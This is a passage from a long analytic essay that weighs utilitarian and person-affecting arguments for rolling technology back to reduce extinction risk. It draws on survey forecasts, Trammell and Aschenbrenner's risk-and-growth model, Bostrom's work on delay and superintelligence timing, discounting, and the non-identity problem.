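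More recent estimates focus on AI, and most are higher. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues, and released the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at one of those companies, Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

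The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in May and June 2026 and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median is 10% for catastrophes caused by AI and 15% for those from any cause. Most such catastrophes would leave survivors. In the 2022 tournament, forecasts for extinction from AI were between a sixth and a quarter of those for catastrophe from AI. Applying the same proportions to the 10% figure gives roughly a 2% chance of extinction.

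Estimates for engineered pandemics are scarcer and older. The tournament's funders worried that a long public discussion would spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about pathogens only in a single survey afterwards. The 0.01% in the table comes from answers that nobody had to defend in debate, so it deserves less confidence than the figure for AI.

The low estimates of nuclear risk matter as much as the high estimates of AI risk when choosing a target year. Returning to 1924 instead of 2010 would remove nuclear weapons but also give up antibiotics, and both Ord and the superforecasters put the chance of extinction or permanent collapse from nuclear war at 0.1% or less. The superforecasters do think nuclear weapons are more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% compared with 2.13%), so the main benefit of abolishing them would be preventing disasters that humanity would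 survive.

### The natural background

Even if all humans were foragers, an asteroid, a supervolcano or some danger nobody has thought of could wipe them out. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) worked out how large the total natural risk could be, given how long humans have already survived. If the yearly risk is *h*, the chance of surviving *T* years is about e^(−hT). If *h* were high, our long survival would have been very unlikely.

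| Survival record | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving that long | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | Under 1 in a million | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Genus *Homo*, about 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

The annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites the tightest bound, below 1 in 870,000. That bound is less secure than it looks because it relies on the survival of the genus *Homo*. Neanderthals and several other species of the genus died out, so the genus has a better survival record than a typical species within it.

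Even with the middle bound, natural risk is at most a tenth of the superforecasters' total and about a sixtieth of the experts'. Nearly all the risk this century comes from human activity, so a rollback could in principle remove nearly all of it. The survival record is also the best evidence for Murphy's proposal, since people lived by foraging for most of that time.

### How risk adds up over time

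A dangerous technology can create two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having thousands of nuclear missiles on alert. Transition risk comes once, from passing through a step such as building the first superintelligence. *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner on whether faster progress is dangerous, begins with state risk.

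In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Write δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level. The probability of surviving to time *T* is

S = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(A) dt)

The integral of the hazard rate over time is the area under its graph. A hazard rate of 0.2% a year for a century gives an area of 0.2, and so does 0.02% a year for a thousand years. The chance of survival is 82% in both cases.

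Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the same area under the hazard curve by level of technology instead of by year. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there. If the world will eventually pass through every level, moving faster means less time at each one and less total risk, even if the hazard rate rises for a while.

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risk of existential catastrophe falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. If technology stays at one level forever, the yearly risk never falls, and a catastrophe is eventually certain, however small that risk is.

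How soon this matters depends on the hazard rates and how they change. The earlier rollback illustration used rates of 0.2% in the baseline world and 0.02% in the rolled-back world. Suppose the baseline rate halves every century as people learn to control their technology, while the rolled-back rate stays constant.

| Years from now | Survival, baseline | Survival, rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 98% |
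| 1,000 | 75% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 75% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 14% |

The rollback is safer for about 1,440 years and more dangerous after that. If it instead reduced the hazard rate to 1 in 870,000, it would remain safer for about 250,000 years. So the argument that technological stagnation is fatal depends on the size of the remaining hazard, which might be very small among foragers who never rebuilt anything.

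The comparison also changes if the baseline hazard rate never falls. At a constant 0.2% a year, humanity would last 500 years on average, compared with 5,000 years at 0.02%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the two cases alike because a catastrophe is eventually certain in both. But for a utilitarian, the extra 4,500 years could be worth a great deal.

### The return to 1924

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the danger of going backwards by imagining a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been much lower then. But if people industrialised again, they would largely relive the nuclear standoffs, heavy emissions and biological dangers of the past century. If this cycle repeated enough times, a catastrophe would be practically inevitable.

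Suppose that each replay carries a 5% risk. The chance of surviving 20 of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

With a new start every 500 years, 20 replays would take 10,000 years. The 5% is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.5% per replay, which is closer to the superforecasters' view of nuclear war, the chance of surviving 20 replays is 90%. We can infer little about which figure is better from humanity's survival of the original century, because humanity would have had a 95% chance of surviving even at the higher risk, and because only survivors could be here to consider the evidence.

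A replay could also go differently because people would know from the start that nuclear weapons were possible. They might ban them early, or they might just as well build them sooner. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had to persuade others that a bomb was worth trying. After a rollback, every general would already know that a bomb works.

Let *q* be the chance of getting safely through the dangers that still lie ahead in the baseline world, *r* the risk of a replay, and *q′* the chance of getting through the later dangers after it. A temporary rollback improves humanity's long-run chances only if

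(1 − r)q′ > q

If *q* is 80% and *r* is 5%, then *q′* has to exceed 84%. The world has to be better prepared when it reaches the same point again, just to offset the risk of getting back there.

This argument does not apply to a permanent prohibition, but Skrbina expects that later generations may rebuild, so the replay is a real drawback of his plan.

### Reasons the result might not hold

Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their basic model gives no reason to think the hazard rate will ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding up its development in the belief that this trend will reverse is a "blind hope".

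They support the hope with a second model, in which a government can give up some consumption for safety. The government chooses a fraction *x* of the highest possible consumption, *A*, so people consume *Ax*. Their formula allows, for example, a hazard rate proportional to *Ax*². In that case, if *A* becomes four times as large while *x* falls to a quarter of its earlier value, people consume as much as before and the hazard rate falls to a quarter. A richer society can therefore become much safer without consuming less than it did before.

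A rich society has more reason to give up consumption for safety, because additional consumption adds less to its welfare and it has a better future to protect. In the model, a society accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive while it is poor and eventually restricts them severely as it grows rich. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich.

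If this is right, a rollback would make people poor again and therefore more willing to accept danger. A hungry country would be slow to give up a risky crop technology, and one that had only just regained tractors would probably not spend much on disease surveillance. But the argument assumes that governments weigh costs and benefits well, at least eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think actual policy is far from that standard. Rivalry between countries is one reason, since a government that restrains its own companies bears the whole cost but shares the safety with every other country.

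The result also holds only if all technologies speed up or slow down together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and only the dangerous technology accelerates. The total risk is finite if that technology grows slowly but infinite if it grows faster, so acceleration makes a catastrophe certain. This supports differential technological development, such as slowing pathogen engineering while speeding up vaccines. It gives little support to a general rollback, which of all the ways to slow technology comes closest to the across-the-board change that the model gives reason to avoid.

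Transition risk is a more serious exception. Suppose future progress involves ten dangerous inventions, each with a 2% chance of destroying humanity. The chance of surviving all ten is 82%, whether people make them over a decade or over a millennium. If people stop for good after three, the chance of survival is 94%. In this example, delay alone doesn't change the total risk, but never making the later inventions removes the risk they carry.

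Speed can still matter if it changes how dangerous each step is. In the model, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ and halves the number of years. If ζ (zeta) is 2, the yearly risk quadruples over half as many years, so total risk doubles. Total risk stays the same if ζ is 1 and falls by about 30% if ζ is 0.5. Nobody has measured ζ, and it probably varies between technologies. Hurried AI developers may skip tests, which suggests a ζ above 1 for AI.

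A world that avoids a dangerous step may still face other risks that the step would have ended. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk but would afterwards protect humanity from everything else. A world without it would accumulate the same 10% risk in about 530 years at a hazard rate of 0.02% a year, or in about 92,000 years at a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year. If superintelligence would not bring such protection, avoiding it is safer over any period. But a narrow restriction could avoid the same step without returning technology to its 1924 or 1750 level.

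### Whether the technology would come back

History suggests that people rebuild. Greeks stopped writing after their Bronze Age civilisation collapsed around 1200 BCE, and started again about four centuries later with a different script. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, but most of their techniques survived. Farming began independently in several parts of the world once the climate stabilised after the last ice age, so foragers who wanted to farm would probably manage it again. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it started only once and then spread.

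People industrialising again after a rollback would have a large advantage over those who did it first, because they would know from the start that electricity, antibiotics and flight are possible. Much of the time between the first steam pumps and the first power stations was spent finding out what was possible. Lost skills would still slow reindustrialisation, and historical analogies are consistent with it taking anywhere from two centuries to several thousand years.

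The usual reason for thinking that a second industrialisation might fail is a lack of fuel. RWallace's *Why safety is not safe* (2009), a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical far future of horse-drawn carts, in which the oil ran out long ago and people barely believe the old stories about it. Readers argued over whether this could happen, and in particular whether scrap metal from the ruins could replace the depleted ores or would be too scattered to collect.

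Most of the easily extracted oil is gone, but known coal reserves would last more than a century at the present rate of use, and much of that coal is near enough to the surface for open pits. A deliberate rollback would leave it in the ground, unlike a collapse after another century of mining. Without coal, people could use water power and charcoal, as many early mills and ironworks did, but only on a limited scale. By a common rule of thumb, an acre of woodland supplies about as much energy each year as a ton of coal. Britain mined roughly 15 million tons a year around 1800, so replacing that coal would have required woodland covering about a quarter of the island. Scarce fuel would probably slow redevelopment and limit its scale, but not prevent it.

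The prohibition itself might hold people back for longer than the lack of fuel. Japan's rulers restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century, and the country used few guns for about two hundred years, though historians dispute how deliberate this was. China gave up its great ocean-going fleets in the fifteenth century, for political reasons that RWallace says nobody fully understands. In both cases, foreign ships eventually arrived from countries that had not given up these technologies.

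RWallace concludes that progress has survived because whenever one civilisation faltered, another carried on, and that globalisation may leave no outsiders to do so. A worldwide rollback would deliberately leave no outsiders, which might help it last longer than Japan's restrictions did, but every village, sect and province would still have to resist rebuilding. Even if the yearly chance of a breakdown were only 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the earlier treaty example, the prohibition would probably fail within a thousand years and almost certainly within ten thousand.

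### Dangers that remain or grow

Some of today's dangerous technology would outlast the society that made it. About 12,000 nuclear warheads exist. Most modern designs use tritium, half of which decays in about 12 years, so they would become unreliable without maintenance. But their plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years. Governments would have to dismantle the warheads and dispose of the material while they still had the industry to do it, and each would want to be the last to disarm. The smallpox samples still kept in two laboratories pose a similar problem on a smaller scale.

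The rolled-back world would also lose its defences against asteroids. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. Astronomers have found nearly all the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none of those is on course to hit Earth this century. People with the technology of 1750 could not keep monitoring asteroids or deflect one.

Losing every defence against natural extinction would add little risk over a century. Early humans had no defences against asteroids, and the survival record already reflects that. If the tightest bound is right, the loss would add at most about 0.01 percentage points of risk per century, though the same yearly rate would add up to a 68% risk over a million years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave this out of their model and point out that including it would strengthen the case against stagnation.

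Pandemics are harder to assess. After a rollback, people would have no new vaccines and few effective drugs, but diseases would spread more slowly, by ship and horse instead of aircraft. The Black Death still crossed Eurasia that way. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from natural pathogens by 2100 at 0.0018%, but they gave a 1% chance to a natural pandemic that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Most of the harm from lost medical defences would therefore appear as deaths in *W*, not in *p*.

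A disaster that kills a given share of people brings a smaller population closer to extinction. If 99.9% of people died, 8.2 million would survive today, 800,000 in a world with the population of 1750, and 8,000 among 8 million foragers. The last figure is close to the 5,000 that the tournament counted as extinction. But scattered bands that feed themselves are much less likely to lose 99.9% of their members at once than cities that all depend on the same power stations and ports.

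Poor harvests would be more dangerous too. After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, crops failed the next summer in parts of Europe, North America and China. Industrial societies can ship grain across oceans and produce some food without much sunlight, but a farming society with slow transport would have to rely on what each region had stored. Humans with only stone tools survived eruptions larger than Tambora, so famine is again more of a threat to *W* than to *p*.

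### Risk removed, postponed or reduced by preparation

The promised reduction in risk depends heavily on what happens after the prohibition, so an analyst should split it into three parts. Risk is removed if people never take the dangerous step again. It is postponed if they redevelop the technology and face the same step with the same chance of disaster. It is reduced by preparation if they use the delay to make the step safer.

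Postponing a risk has some value, because people get to live in the meantime. It raises *p*₁ but lowers *V*₁, since the danger is still present after the century ends. Raising *p* while leaving *V* unchanged counts the postponed risk as if it had been removed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how safety research during a pause in AI development could reduce the risk of catastrophe. One part of the hazard depends on how capable AI systems are, and another depends on how fast they improve. During a pause, the second part stops, while the first continues but shrinks as safety research advances. The model's main calibration assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe without a pause, which is a starting point for the model and not an estimate of the real risk. Each year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36. If one such year came before any of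 the danger and added no risk of its own, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 39%.

People still face hazards while they wait, so *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates the benefit of each month of pause by subtracting that month's hazard from the later hazard that new safety knowledge prevents. The result depends on when the pause begins and how much effort goes into safety during it. In one version of the model, the pause could start at any time in the first 17 months, but the best time was a little after month nine. An early start may not be best partly because more capable AI systems can change how productive safety research is.

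That counts against using a deep rollback to prepare. Researchers with the tools of 1750 could not test a safer AI system or develop a vaccine against an engineered virus. They could still work on ethics, law and the causes of war. A few generations of peace might produce institutions that handle the next dangerous invention better than ours would, but poor harvests and rebellions might equally produce worse ones. Skrbina is unwilling to plan for people 500 years from now, which makes it less likely that anyone would prepare on their behalf.

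To calculate the split, let *D* be the risk of the dangerous step, *a* the probability that humanity never takes it, and *m* the fraction of the risk that preparation removes if humanity does take it.

Removed: aD

Reduced by preparation: (1 − a)mD

Postponed: (1 − a)(1 − m)D

The next table compares a deep rollback with a ten-year narrow restriction, assuming a risk of 10%. All inputs are illustrative, and results are in percentage points.

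| | *a* | *m* | Removed | Reduced by preparation | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep rollback | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Ten-year restriction | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The rollback looks better than the restriction for this century, because it delays the whole danger for longer. In the long run it leaves more of the danger in place, and redevelopment adds the risk of a replay. If the replay carries a 5% risk, the total after redevelopment is

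1 − (0.95 × 0.91) ≈ 13.6%

With an 80% chance of redevelopment, the rolled-back world's long-run risk is about 10.8%, slightly more than the 10% baseline. The rollback would need at least a 26% chance of being permanent to lower the risk below the baseline, and about a 63% chance to lower it below the risk under the restriction.

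## Deciding whose welfare counts and what the future is worth

A rollback that lowered the long-run risk of extinction could still be a mistake if it made the future much less valuable. The future's value depends partly on whose welfare counts. On the total view, the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of welfare, counting everyone who ever lives. A person-affecting view, as used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. If everyone died tomorrow, a person-affecting utilitarian would count the loss as about eight billion lives cut short, and a total utilitarian would add the lives of everyone who could have lived afterwards.

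### Delay and permanent loss

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10 billion people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers could run minds like ours. He assumed these lives would be worth living, since a civilisation able to reach other stars could probably provide decent conditions.

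Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the available time, while extinction wastes all of it. If the settled future lasted a billion years, for instance, ten million years would be 1% of it. He therefore thinks that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same ratio, a thousand-year delay would be justified if it reduced the risk by 0.0001 percentage points.

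A supporter of rollback could welcome this result, but it applies only to delays. Bostrom's paper used "astronomical waste" for the loss from expanding late, but many writers now use it for the loss from never expanding, according to a wiki entry titled *astronomical waste*. Apart from any effect on the risk, a temporary rollback would only delay expansion, while a permanent one would give it up altogether.

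Bostrom counts both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes. In a later paper, which Goff (2025) summarises, he divided existential risks into four classes. One is permanent stagnation, in which civilisation lasts a long time but its technology stays far below what is possible. A permanent return to 1750 fits that description almost exactly. Governments that carried it out would cause one kind of existential catastrophe to make another kind less likely.

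However, a definition can't show that stagnation is bad. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Existential risk is badly named*, argues that nearly every ethical view gives reasons to prevent extinction, but the importance of preventing stagnation depends heavily on which future someone finds desirable. A person who thinks thousands of generations of contented farmers would be a fine future for humanity has no reason to call it a catastrophe. Total utilitarians have less freedom to choose which future they prefer, because they have to estimate how many farmers there would be, how well they would live and for how long.

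### How much of the future a rollback must keep

If we leave the first century's losses aside, *W* drops out of the inequality, and the rollback is better when p₁V₁ > p₀V₀. Dividing both sides by p₁V₀ gives

V₁/V₀ > p₀/p₁

The left side is the share of the baseline future's value that the rolled-back future keeps. If the chance of surviving the century is 90% in the baseline world and 99% after a rollback, this share must exceed 0.90/0.99, or about 91%. Including the first century's losses raises the threshold slightly, to 91.5% if the rollback destroyed 60% of the century's welfare and V₀ were worth a hundred such centuries.

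The next table assumes, generously, that a rollback removes all risk of extinction for the century.

| Risk of extinction in the baseline world | Share of the future's value that the rollback must keep |
|---|---|
| 1%, the median superforecaster's estimate | 99% |
| 6%, the median expert's estimate | 94% |
| 20%, illustrative | 80% |
| 95%, illustrative | 5% |

Only someone who thinks the baseline world is nearly doomed can accept a much poorer future in exchange for safety. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is nearly doomed if somebody builds superintelligence, but their own remedy would avoid that danger and keep most of the future's value.

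If neither world ever left Earth, the rolled-back world's 800 million people would produce about a tenth as much welfare each year as the baseline world's 8.2 billion, assuming equal happiness. To keep 91% of the baseline world's total welfare, the rolled-back world would have to last more than nine times as long. That is conceivable if the baseline world stays dangerous forever.

The condition is much harder to meet if the baseline world might settle other stars. Suppose a steady population of 800 million lived on Earth for 870,000 years, the average survival time at the lowest estimate of natural risk. That would amount to about 7 × 10¹⁴ years of life. A billion years of settlement with Bostrom's 10²³ people would contain 10³² years of life, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching that future would be worth more in expectation than the whole rolled-back one. Many philosophers distrust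 arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else, and they call the willingness to accept them fanaticism. However, one can think that a civilisation with rockets has a better chance than one in a trillion without being fanatical in this sense.

A temporary rollback avoids this loss but exposes humanity to the original danger again when people redevelop the technology. In the earlier illustration, the chance of getting through everything was about 86% with redevelopment, compared with 90% in the baseline world. If the prohibition never ended, the simple future would have to be worth at least 90% of the baseline one for the rollback to do as well. Uncertainty about whether people would rebuild doesn't help the case for a rollback, because a mixture of the two possibilities can't be better than the better of them. A temporary rollback would do better than the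 baseline if preparation removed about half of the original danger instead of a tenth, but the restriction in that illustration achieved as much with a delay of only ten years.

### Persistent risk, population and discounting

All of this assumes that *V* is very large. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that a high level of existential risk makes that unlikely. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk *r* in every century and that each century is worth *W*. The value of the future after this century, given survival, is then

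V = W + (1 − r)W + (1 − r)²W + … = W/r

Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *r*, so the gain is r × W/r, which equals *W*, the value of one century. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) explains that eliminating this century's risk can therefore be worth no more than the century itself. This is because humanity's future will probably be short anyway if the risk is high, and there is little risk to remove if it is low.

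In the earlier comparison, a narrow restriction removed 70% of the century's risk for 2% of its welfare, while a rollback removed 90% of the risk for 60% of the welfare. On Thorstad's assumptions, and if later centuries stay the same, the restriction yields a net gain of 0.68 centuries' worth of welfare and the rollback 0.30. The rollback is still better than doing nothing, but it is worse than the restriction for any value of *r*.

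A permanent rollback would reduce the risk in later centuries too, and Thorstad's limit doesn't apply to that. If each century is worth W₀ with risk r₀ in the baseline world and W₁ with risk r₁ in the rolled-back world, the expected totals are W₀/r₀ and W₁/r₁. The rollback is then better when

W₁/W₀ > r₁/r₀

A rollback that cut existential risk per century to a tenth of its level would be worthwhile if it kept just over a tenth of each century's welfare. Persistent danger therefore weakens the case for making one century safe but strengthens the case for a lasting change. The utilitarian case for a permanent rollback is strongest for someone who thinks that advanced technology will always be about this dangerous and that people will never settle beyond Earth.

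The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.01% in every later one. *V* is then worth 10,000 centuries, and removing this century's risk is worth 1,000 centuries. Anyone who claims that the future has astronomical value therefore has to explain why the risk will soon fall so far. If that explanation is right, giving up the technology permanently looks like a terrible mistake.

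Gustav Alexandrie and the economist Maya Eden argue that, in standard population models, some other interventions benefit people in the far future at least as cost-effectively as preventing extinction. In the simplest kind of model, the number of children per person doesn't depend on the size of the population. If 1% fewer people live to have children now, every later generation is 1% smaller, which loses about as much future welfare as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. In such a model, an abrupt rollback that killed half of humanity would be about as bad for the future as a 50% risk of extinction.

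That model is unrealistic over long periods because food and land eventually limit growth. If land sets the limit, a population that loses half its members can recover within a few centuries, and the early deaths have little effect on the distant future. But the limit also depends on technology, so a permanent return to the tools of 1750 would keep every later generation small, while a temporary return would not. Both kinds of model therefore provide an argument against a permanent rollback, and they differ mainly in how much the deaths during the transition affect later generations.

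Discounting can shrink *V* still more. Someone with a pure time preference gives future welfare less weight simply because it comes later. If welfare stays constant and the discount rate is ρ per year, the future after the first century is worth

V/W = 1/(e^(100ρ) − 1)

At a discount rate of 1% a year, everything after the first century is worth only 0.58 times as much as that century, compared with 9.5 times as much at 0.1%. The earlier illustrative rollback was better than the baseline only if *V* was worth at least about 7 centuries, which requires a discount rate below about 0.14% a year. It was better than the narrow restriction only if *V* was worth at least 29 centuries, which requires a rate below about 0.03%. Growing welfare would offset some of the discount, but a rolled-back world would have little growth.

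Utilitarians usually reject pure time preference. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which is hard to justify. They do discount for the chance that humanity won't exist to enjoy the benefit, but *p* and the hazard rate already include that chance, so a further discount would count it twice. Bostrom suggests that his conclusion could hold under some discounting, and that utilitarians may have to compromise if their actions could affect infinitely many people. But his exchange rate of ten million years for a percentage point fails even at a discount rate of 0.001% a year, because welfare ten million years away would then count for practically nothing.

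### What people alive today could gain from superintelligence

In the same 2003 paper, Bostrom considered what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. Extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this loss was comparable to the continuing harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not always come first. He added that some living people might survive long enough to benefit from settling space, perhaps because of medicine that stops ageing, which gives a person-affecting utilitarian a reason to want faster technological progress as well as safety.

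Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turned this thought into a set of models. The simplest compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

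(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. The threshold depends on how long and how good life would be after a successful launch.

| Remaining years after success | Quality of life compared with now | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | The same | 33.3% |
| 60 | Twice as good | 66.7% |
| 1,400 | The same | 97.1% |
| 1,400 | Ten times as good | 99.7% |

Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient might wait for a better surgeon, so in his next model, safety research reduces the risk over time. If research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and a little over nine years when it starts at 50%. Someone who discounts future years of life at 3% would wait longer, 2.6 years in the first case and 11.3 in the second. In more detailed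 versions, a pause is most useful after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test that system.

Some results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and research makes no progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately when all years count equally, but never to launch when the discount rate is 3%. The figure of 1,400 years is also an assumption about medicine that nobody has developed. The argument works only if a gain of that kind is likely, because launching at a high risk makes little sense if success adds only a few healthy years.

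Bostrom says that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". He leaves future generations for later work, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, secret projects might continue, enforcement might lead to totalitarian rule, or a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban. The last two concerns are stronger for a rollback, which would need stricter enforcement and would be meant to last.

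### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of hiding behind these disclaimers. The thought of Bostrom's paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. He thinks the model leaves out what people want, since most would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life if it carried even a 1% risk of AI killing everyone. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

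Consent has no weight of its own in a utilitarian calculation, but preferences matter directly to utilitarians who think that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Many people want their grandchildren to have children, or want human civilisation to continue. If everyone died, those wishes would go unfulfilled, even though the grandchildren don't exist yet. Häggström's demand would also be a serious obstacle to a rollback, because few people would vote to give up antibiotics, even if a majority of humanity might well vote to delay superintelligence.

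LessWrong readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections. Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people have values that a count of healthy years misses, such as wanting to live in a world they understand. habryka compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who is indifferent to killing others to live longer. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a small chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here.

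Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the view himself but thinks it may form part of a more plausible one, like a party in a "moral parliament". He added that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they weighed everyone who might ever live equally. Habryka answered that governments plan decades or centuries ahead for climate change and nuclear waste storage. Another reader cited survey research in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. Both sides may be right about public opinion, since people can care about humanity's future and still care much more about their parents and children, but this doesn't settle what people ought to care about.

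In a more technical reply, one commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future people altogether. The commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make later generations more likely to exist. With a 20% initial risk and 10% annual progress, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table rose by at least four years. A small concern for the future therefore changes the best launch date a great deal, at least when living people expect such large gains that they can easily give up a tenth of their life expectancy.

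The same commenter pointed out that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of humanity, because both have the same expected death toll and leave the same expected number of people to enjoy long lives. But in the second case the survivors could have descendants, and on the total view that difference matters more than anything else.

### A rollback for people alive today

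The same method works for a rollback. Suppose it would cut the average living person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 20 through famine, lost medicine and disorder. If the baseline world faces an immediate risk of death *x*, existing people gain only if

20 > (1 − x) × 40

so *x* must be above 50%. If the quality of their remaining years also fell by a fifth, *x* would have to be above 60%.

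The condition is harder to meet when the danger is spread over time, as real dangers are, because many people would die of other causes first. Bostrom's models use a constant annual risk of death of 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. Adding a yearly extinction risk of *h* shortens this to 1/(0.025 + *h*) years. The last column of the table shows the largest loss of life expectancy that a rollback could impose on the average living person and still meet the condition, if it removed all of the extinction risk at once.

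| Yearly risk of extinction | Remaining life expectancy | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08%, about 6% by 2100 | 38.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.2%, as in the earlier illustrations | 37.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 1% | 28.6 years | 11.4 years |
| 2.5% | 20.0 years | 20.0 years |

If the median expert's forecast is right, any rollback that shortened existing people's lives by more than about 15 months on average would do them more harm than good. A slow rollback might stay within that limit if hospitals and fertiliser plants closed last, but it would also remove the risk slowly, so many people alive today would die before most of the benefit arrived.

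Disasters with survivors matter much more on this view than on the total view. For people alive now, a 20% chance of losing half of humanity is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. Nuclear war therefore gets far more weight, and forecasts of catastrophe deserve attention as well as forecasts of extinction. Including the catastrophe forecasts could raise the acceptable loss somewhat, though probably not to anywhere near 20 years.

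The prospect of longer lives counts strongly against a rollback. If living people had even a 10% chance of 1,400 more years in the baseline world, their average life expectancy would be 176 years. A rollback that left them with 20 years would benefit them only if it averted an immediate risk above 89%. The economist Charles Jones also finds that people will accept much more risk if AI lengthens lives. A narrow ban on superintelligence would give up any longer lives that depend on it, but biologists could keep looking for treatments for ageing, which a general rollback would also stop.

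An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. People with type 1 diabetes would lose nearly all their remaining years, while a subsistence farmer who uses no fertiliser and lives far from a clinic might lose few. Many utilitarians count each lost year equally. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, including the sick, so they probably have a further reason to oppose a rollback.

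The person-affecting view would also make a rollback unstable. Once the rollback was complete, only the people alive then would count. They would gain from rebuilding vaccines and antibiotics, and any disaster from the technologies that followed would mostly hit people not yet born. Each generation that reasoned this way would have a motive to end the prohibition. A supporter who wants the prohibition to last therefore needs people to care about later generations. The total view gives those generations full weight, but it also counts their lost potential.

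### Children who would not otherwise exist

Nearly everyone who would grow up after a century-long rollback has yet to be born, and the rollback would affect which people are born. It would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so different sperm would fertilise different eggs. Within a few generations, a world with the rollback would have almost no people in common with a world without it. Bostrom notes that most actions with a significant effect on the future have this consequence.

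This leads to the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a girl born a century after the rollback dies of measles at age six, and her life was worth living. A vaccine would have saved her, and the baseline world would have had one. But she would never have existed in that world, so it is hard to say that the rollback made her worse off.

A view that counts only existing people leaves out the deaths that make deep rollbacks seem so terrible. Once everyone alive today had died, Murphy's foragers could lose half their children for ten thousand years and none of those deaths would count. The view also leaves out the later people whose existence a rollback might protect, so supporters of a rollback can't use it to dismiss the child deaths and then appeal to humanity's survival.

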